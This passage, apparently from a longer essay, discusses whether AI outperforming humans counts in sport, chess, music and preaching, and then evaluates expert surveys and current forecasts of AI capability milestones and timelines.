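Even a perfect robot runner might not win a race in the sense that matters to spectators. The philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A sprinter could cover 100 metres faster by car but agrees to do it on foot, with a human body, and those limits make the result interesting. On this view, Tiangong Ultra has beaten Bolt's time in roughly the way that a car does, because it does not run with a human body.

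Sports bodies already treat some human performances this way. In 2019 Eliud Kipchoge ran the marathon distance in under two hours, but it did not count as a world record, partly because teams of pacemakers took turns running with him. Nobody doubts his time, but the officials wanted records to compare people who had faced the same difficulties.

Hirano usually tries to guess what an opponent expects and to attack when the opponent seems discouraged. She noticed that Ace gave no signs she could read and carried on after a mistake. This made Ace harder to beat, but it removed a contest of nerves that many spectators come to see.

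Chess is the longest test of whether people still care about an activity after machines become better at it. Nearly three decades after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the game is very popular. The site Chess.com had about 100 million registered members at the end of 2022 and passed 200 million in 2025. Engines play much better chess than people do, but their public tournaments attract small audiences. In 2021, more than 100,000 people at once watched PogChamps, a tournament for internet celebrities who could barely play.

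Registered members are not all active players, and lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* explain much of the boom. Engines may also have helped, because broadcasts use them to show amateurs who is winning. Still, the figures show that people do not necessarily lose interest in an activity once a machine is best at it. Players also want anyone who secretly follows an engine's advice banned, even though that advice produces better chess.

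Concert attendance also supports this, though less clearly. The promoter Live Nation counted about 98 million concertgoers in 2019 and 151 million in 2024, but some of that growth came from buying other companies, and most of it came before AI songs were common. Better evidence is that people have been able to hear nearly flawless recordings at home for decades, and they still pay far more to stand in a crowd and hear a singer who sometimes misses a note.

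Audiences don't always need the singer to be there, though. More than two million people have seen *ABBA Voyage*, a London show in which digital figures of the four members perform with a live backing band. The figures reproduce real people's voices and movements, so the show's success doesn't mean an artificial performer has outdone human ones.

### Robot preachers

Experiments have compared robot preachers with human ones. Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, has had a robot preacher called Mindar since 2019. A team led by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Kai Chi Yam surveyed 398 visitors who had heard a sermon from either Mindar or a human priest. Those who heard Mindar found the preacher less credible and gave less money to the temple.

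The team had not randomly assigned these visitors to a preacher, so the two groups may have differed from the start. It therefore ran a second study at a Taoist temple in Singapore, randomly assigning 239 people to hear either a person or a humanoid robot called Pepper. The robot again had less credibility and brought in smaller donations.

Both robots recited sermons that people had prepared, so the studies tested the preacher, not an AI's ability to write. Stiff, mechanical delivery could also explain some of the result. But in a third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon, and researchers told half of them that an AI had written it. Those readers found it less credible, partly because they doubted that an AI could think or feel. This resembles the label effect in fiction, but the reason is more specific.

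Jackson and colleagues connect the result to a theory of how religions spread. According to the theory, people learn what to believe partly from others who visibly make sacrifices for their beliefs, as a monk does by giving up marriage and property. A robot has nothing to give up, so if the theory is right, a better voice or a more eloquent sermon would help it only a little.

The results were more favourable to AI in Lucerne, where a chapel put an AI Jesus in its confessional for two months in 2024. It talked with visitors but did not hear confessions. About two-thirds of the roughly 230 people who gave feedback described a spiritual experience. These people were probably unusually open to the idea, since they had chosen to talk to an AI Jesus and respond, and nobody compared them with visitors who had talked to a priest. Their responses still show that some people will accept an AI in a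 religious conversation, at least as a novelty.

### Whether the preference will last

All this evidence comes from people who grew up with human athletes, singers and priests, and their preference for humans may weaken. When cinemas replaced their orchestras with recorded sound in the late 1920s, thousands of American musicians lost their jobs. In 1930 their union ran newspaper advertisements that showed a robot playing instruments and asked the public to demand living musicians, but the public soon stopped missing them.

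Yet concerts survived the same technology, probably because concertgoers came for the musicians, while cinema audiences came for the film that the orchestra accompanied. People's preference for a human is probably weakest where the human's work was only a means to something else. By that test, towel folders are more likely to be replaced by machines than tennis players are.

Audiences who prefer human work also have to know who did it, or they can end up getting less and less of it. Readers buy novels without being told that AI wrote part of them, and many Deezer users have AI songs in their playlists but believe they have none. A congregation can't easily tell whether its priest wrote Sunday's sermon or asked Claude for it.

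People can regain the preference when they discover they have been deceived. The pop duo Milli Vanilli sold millions of records but lost their Grammy in 1990 after it emerged that other people had done the singing, even though the recordings themselves had not changed. Sport is better protected against such deception than recorded music or sermons, because spectators can see who is running. Chess is less protected, so its organisers put much effort into catching players who secretly use engines.

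### Exceptions or a different kind of activity

One can treat these activities as exceptions to the claim that AI now outperforms people at everything a culture values, since cultures value races, concerts and worship. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes preaching among the cultural roles that AI could take over. If congregations trust a machine preacher less than a human one and donate less, the machine is doing the job worse. Excluding such cases because they require a human would make the claim suspiciously easy to defend.

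The opposing view is that "outperform" makes sense only when both sides are attempting the same thing. It would be odd, for example, to say that Usain Bolt is worse than a car at driving. Similarly, a machine can compose a better apology than the person who caused the hurt, but it cannot be the one who is sorry. Better technology would not change this, so we learn nothing about what AI can do by counting it as a defeat for AI.

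Both views are right about some cases, and often about different parts of the same activity. Robots have beaten human race times, but the present rules don't allow a robot to become the human champion. An AI may write a very good sermon, but the robots in Kyoto and Singapore did worse than people on measured effects on listeners. This is an exception to the claim, though it could disappear as listeners change. A vow or an act of forgiveness has no such measure, so the claim is false by definition if "every culturally important activity" includes them, and no longer covers everything people value if it leaves them out.

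## Forecasts of these milestones and how they turned out

Since 2016, AI researchers have repeatedly estimated when machines would write a bestselling novel, fold laundry or win a mathematics contest. Enough of these milestones have come due or been reached early to check how accurate the estimates were. Their accuracy also helps us judge how far to trust newer forecasts that AI will soon beat experts at nearly everything.

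### The milestones and their dates

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey with about 740 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. Each person considered only a few milestones, so the sample for each date is much smaller. In 2016, for example, only 27 people estimated when AI would write a bestseller.

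A task counted as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", even if none chose to. The table gives the wording of ten milestones and the year by which respondents gave each a 50% chance of being feasible. The 2016 and 2022 dates are the medians listed in Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, and the 2023 dates are combined forecasts from Grace and colleagues. "By 2033" means only that the forecast fell within ten years.

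| Milestone | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40" | 2026 | 2029 | by 2033 | Unclear |
| Produce a song "indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist" | 2026 | 2027 | by 2028 | Unclear |
| Write fiction "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2046 | 2032 | about 2030 | Unclear |
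| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 2051 | 2027 | by 2033 | Reached in 2025 |
| "Routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Largely reached in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem "without more input from humans" | not asked | not asked | 2050 | Reached in 2026 |
| Fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2021–22 | 2027 | by 2033 | Probably not reached |
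| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets, "using a bipedal robot body" | 2026 | 2032 | by 2033 | Probably reached in 2026 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent but unskilled person | 2023 | 2027 | by 2033 | Reached by 2025 |
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 2019 | 2027 | by 2033 | Reached in 2019 |

None of the surveys covered the Mathematical Olympiad. The closest milestone they included was the Putnam, a contest for university students in North America. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90.

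No robot seems to have raced the fastest people over 5 kilometres. But the robot that won Beijing's half-marathon ran at a pace that would cover that distance in just under 12 minutes, faster than the men's road record of 12:49, set in 2021.

The dates depend on how one processes the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that a combined forecast requires fitting a curve to each person's answers and then merging the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. For the bestseller milestone, Grace and colleagues' method gives 2049 rather than 2046 for the 2016 survey. For the 2022 survey, the plain median is 2032, but their method gives about 2038, according to The Decoder. A separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave 2034. Differences of a few years between surveys therefore mean little.

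### Milestones whose wording leaves the outcome open

A song can be "good enough" for the Top 40 and never get there, because chart positions also depend on promotion and the singer's fame. Breaking Rust reached number one on a country download chart, which doesn't meet the milestone, but the lack of a bigger hit wouldn't show that AI had failed it either. Listeners have preferred Suno's clips to those of independent musicians, so the 2016 forecast of 2026 may well have been right. Testing the milestone about imitating an artist would require playing experienced listeners new songs by the artist and by an AI, and no such test seems to exist for a star.

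The bestseller milestone has the same problem, and its wording also leaves unclear how much a person may help. The most successful self-published novel with substantial AI text sold about 80,000 copies. That might be enough for a bestseller list if most sold within a few weeks, but a person may have done much of the work.

The remaining doubts about mathematics are smaller. The milestone about theorems includes "generating the theorems to prove", but the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had posed. OpenAI's model did prove an important result about circuits that nobody had asked it for. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet the condition "without more input from humans", because Levent Alpöge chose its direction. The counterexample for the invariant subspace problem probably meets it, because Anthropic's model found the counterexample and people only checked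 it and helped with the wording.

The laundry milestone has the clearest wording because it specifies a speed. In early 2026, robots folded towels and T-shirts well but took several times as long as people.

### How accurate the researchers were

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the 2016 forecasts in February 2023. It judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, when the forecasts implied about nine. It also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and what happened:

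*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *o*<sub>*i*</sub>)²,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of event *i*, and *o*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Making every milestone take one and a half times as long would have worsened this to 0.26, and shortening the times by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. When the analysis shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random, the score was 0.31, so the researchers seem to have had some idea of which milestones would come first.

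This result is respectable, but the 2022 survey casts doubt on it. Alexander found that nine milestones had happened by 2023, all earlier than the 2022 respondents had expected. Some had happened before the survey. The poker program Pluribus, for example, beat professionals in 2019, but the respondents forecast that milestone for 2027. ChatGPT met another five about three months after the survey closed, although the typical forecasts for those ranged from four to ten years.

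Alexander suspects that many respondents had no real model of progress and picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty. If so, the forecast dates should move later as time passes, and the typical milestone did move three years later over the six years between the two surveys. For example, the forecast for AI writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades moved from 2023 to 2025, but AI reached that milestone in 2023.

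The errors visible by December 2026 are larger, with some forecasts too early and others too late. The 2016 respondents expected robots to fold laundry almost three decades before AI matched the best Putnam entrants, but AI matched the Putnam entrants first. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem, and it took three. Each forecast date marks a 50% chance, so one early event doesn't prove a forecast bad. But the researchers misjudged the order of events as well as their speed, which suggests that they judged difficulty largely by how hard a task is for people.

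### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do all human work, using two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and "full automation of labor" means that machines could do the same for every occupation. The dates below are when the combined forecast gave each milestone a 10% and a 50% chance of having arrived.

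| Survey | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every job was 69 years later than the date for every task, and the gap was larger in the earlier surveys. But an occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should also be able to do every job.

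AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that some participants answered a question about tasks and others answered one about occupations, so few individuals can have contradicted themselves. Both groups came from the same pool of researchers, though, so the gap between their answers probably reflects the questions more than differences between the groups.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about occupations differed from those about tasks, but they list several possible reasons. People asked about occupations had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may also have considered physical work when asked about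 occupations but not when asked about tasks, or have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed to consider only what was feasible.

The run of difficult examples probably had an important influence on the forecasts, since people did not hold firm opinions to begin with. When people gave the year in which "every task" would have a 50% chance, the answer was 17 years away. When only the format changed, and they gave the chance for fixed years instead, the wait doubled to 34 years.

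Their predictions about which job would be automated last also look worse now. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", which 91 people named, compared with 39 for arts, entertainment and sport combined.

Both definitions are stricter than the claim that AI outperforms people at everything a culture values, because they also require machines to be cheaper. But they are looser in leaving out any advantage that comes from being human, such as acceptance on a jury, which would exclude much of sport and worship.

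### People and AI on one scale

Instead of asking experts for dates, one can measure how fast AI is climbing towards human scores and extend the line. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, did this in 2026. It started from a method called the Rosetta Stone, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had built to compare models that never took the same tests. The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that the model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

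score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

where *a* controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. The lab then entered groups of people as if they were models, using human scores from published studies.

| Group | Capability | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
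| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | Not yet, with GPT-5 at 2.81 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

If *a* is 1, average people would score 12% and top performers 88% on a benchmark where experts score 50%. The forecast extends a straight line through the best three models at each date, and the lab gives it a 95% range of May 2027 to March 2028.

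That range looks much too narrow, because the human end of the scale is so uncertain. The top-performer level is based on two scores of 90%, one from a leading player of a game about guessing where a photograph was taken and the other from a three-time Olympiad gold medallist on a set of school competition problems. Near the top of the curve, a small change in score makes a large difference to the estimated capability. With *a* at 1, an increase from 90% to 95% raises it by 0.75, which is three-quarters of the distance between generalists and experts.

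The scale also covers only technical and scientific questions. The lab left out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense, because people and AI find different things difficult. When the lab included them, the scale ranked average people above experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, while the experts had mostly taken hard science tests. AI used to do badly on the common-sense tests, so the method treated good scores on them as a sign of great ability.

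A reader objected that AI can't have passed average people and experts in any ordinary sense, since both still have jobs. The lab replied that it claims only higher accuracy than real experts on specific questions with fixed answers. Even for such questions, a single date is misleading, because in mathematics the leading companies' internal models had passed the best people by November 2026, almost a year before the forecast date.

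### Whether AI improves only where answers are easy to check

The forecasts missed most badly in mathematics. A common explanation for the fast progress there is that mathematical tasks are verifiable, meaning that their results can be checked quickly and reliably. Developers can have a model attempt each problem many times, mark the attempts with a program, and adjust the model to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Because no person has to read the attempts, this cycle can repeat millions of times. No such program exists for marking a eulogy or a business strategy. On this view, AI will be superhuman at mathematics and coding, while the need for taste, judgement and creativity will hold it back elsewhere.

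Todd replies that this confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. Todd argues that how easily a task can be checked is a matter of degree, and that the same training methods work on tasks that are harder to check, only more slowly. Models also apply some of what they learn from checkable tasks to other tasks. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but expects AI to be superhuman at many such tasks after four more years of current trends.

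Todd's examples vary in strength. One is the claim that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated and bring in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. These figures match those of Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, who sampled only self-published genre novels on Amazon. The figures are averages over more than three years, so Todd understates the recent growth. But lower production costs could explain much of that growth, even if quality hasn't improved.

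Todd also cites the *New York Times* quiz in which readers preferred AI passages to passages by famous authors more than half the time. The majority was small and the passages were short, so the quiz is decent evidence that AI can write an appealing paragraph but very little evidence about novels. Creative writing scores on Text Arena have risen steadily, but they come from people comparing the output of different models, so they don't show how any model compares with a human writer.

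The legal example is stronger. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of long legal assignments, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. That is fast improvement, which is what Todd's argument is about. In four months, the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin went from calling AI's output mostly "garbage" to saying that agents did weeks or months of specialists' work in hours or days. This is one executive's impression, but his earlier skepticism gives it some weight.

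For research taste, Todd cites a benchmark on which models design experiments to improve another model. A model with better taste needs less computing power to reach the same result. Scores began rising faster around the start of 2026. But a computer can measure the result, so a developer could train a model on it directly. There is no such score for choosing a question worth asking, and in Epoch AI's November tests the best models still tended to reuse existing ideas.

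Most evidence about "unverifiable" tasks is limited because showing progress requires grading the work, and whatever makes work gradable also makes it more like mathematics. Using expert opinion as the standard partly avoids this problem. LMCA compares models' verdicts on philosophical arguments with those of experts, and Todd expects models to match experts on it in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues.

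Todd's estimate that harder-to-check work is only a couple of years behind can also be compared with Ramez Naam's figures. Naam found that the tasks models can finish on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long as those they can finish in real work at OpenAI and Google. If task length doubles every *d* months, a gap of *r* times corresponds to a delay of

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*r*)

months. With the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is 18 or 19 months. With the seven months that held from 2019 to 2025, it is about three years. Both are close to Todd's estimate, but the calculation assumes that real work is following the same path as the benchmarks, only later. If it is improving at a slower rate, the gap will widen, and a single comparison can't distinguish the two cases.

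### Forecasts for the next few years

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has one of the shortest current timelines. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every forecaster expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave only a 10% chance of something similar by 2027.

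The forecast assumes that AI will first speed up AI research and then take it over, and that the faster research will soon remove AI's remaining weaknesses. The group's main evidence is an estimate that the first step has begun at one company, Anthropic. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, but the public version of METR's study is heavily redacted.

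Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, is much more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt even very capable tools slowly. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten champion debaters at changing people's minds about policy, but that isn't the same as persuading them to act against their own interests. In November Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that it was no surprise that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

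The AI Futures Project forecasts what AI can do, not how many people use it, so slow adoption is not really an objection to its forecast. The two sides disagree more directly about AI research. Todd argues that finding a more efficient learning algorithm is probably a verifiable task, because researchers can run the algorithm and measure the result. If so, AI could discover, perhaps within a year, an algorithm that lets it learn tasks that are hard to check. But if progress depends more on choosing good questions, the weaknesses that METR and Epoch AI found would slow the research meant to remove them. AI seems good enough at the measurable parts of research to speed it up considerably, but nobody has shown that it can do the rest.

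Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better over short periods than the researchers did over long ones. In a survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But they can still overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best models would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people 24 hours, and thought 40 hours would be a high result. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* raised the guess to more than 100 hours. In November METR estimated that the leading models had reached about a working week, or 40 hours. METR's new set of tasks isn't quite the one Cotra had in mind, but the first forecast seems to have been too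 low and the correction too high.
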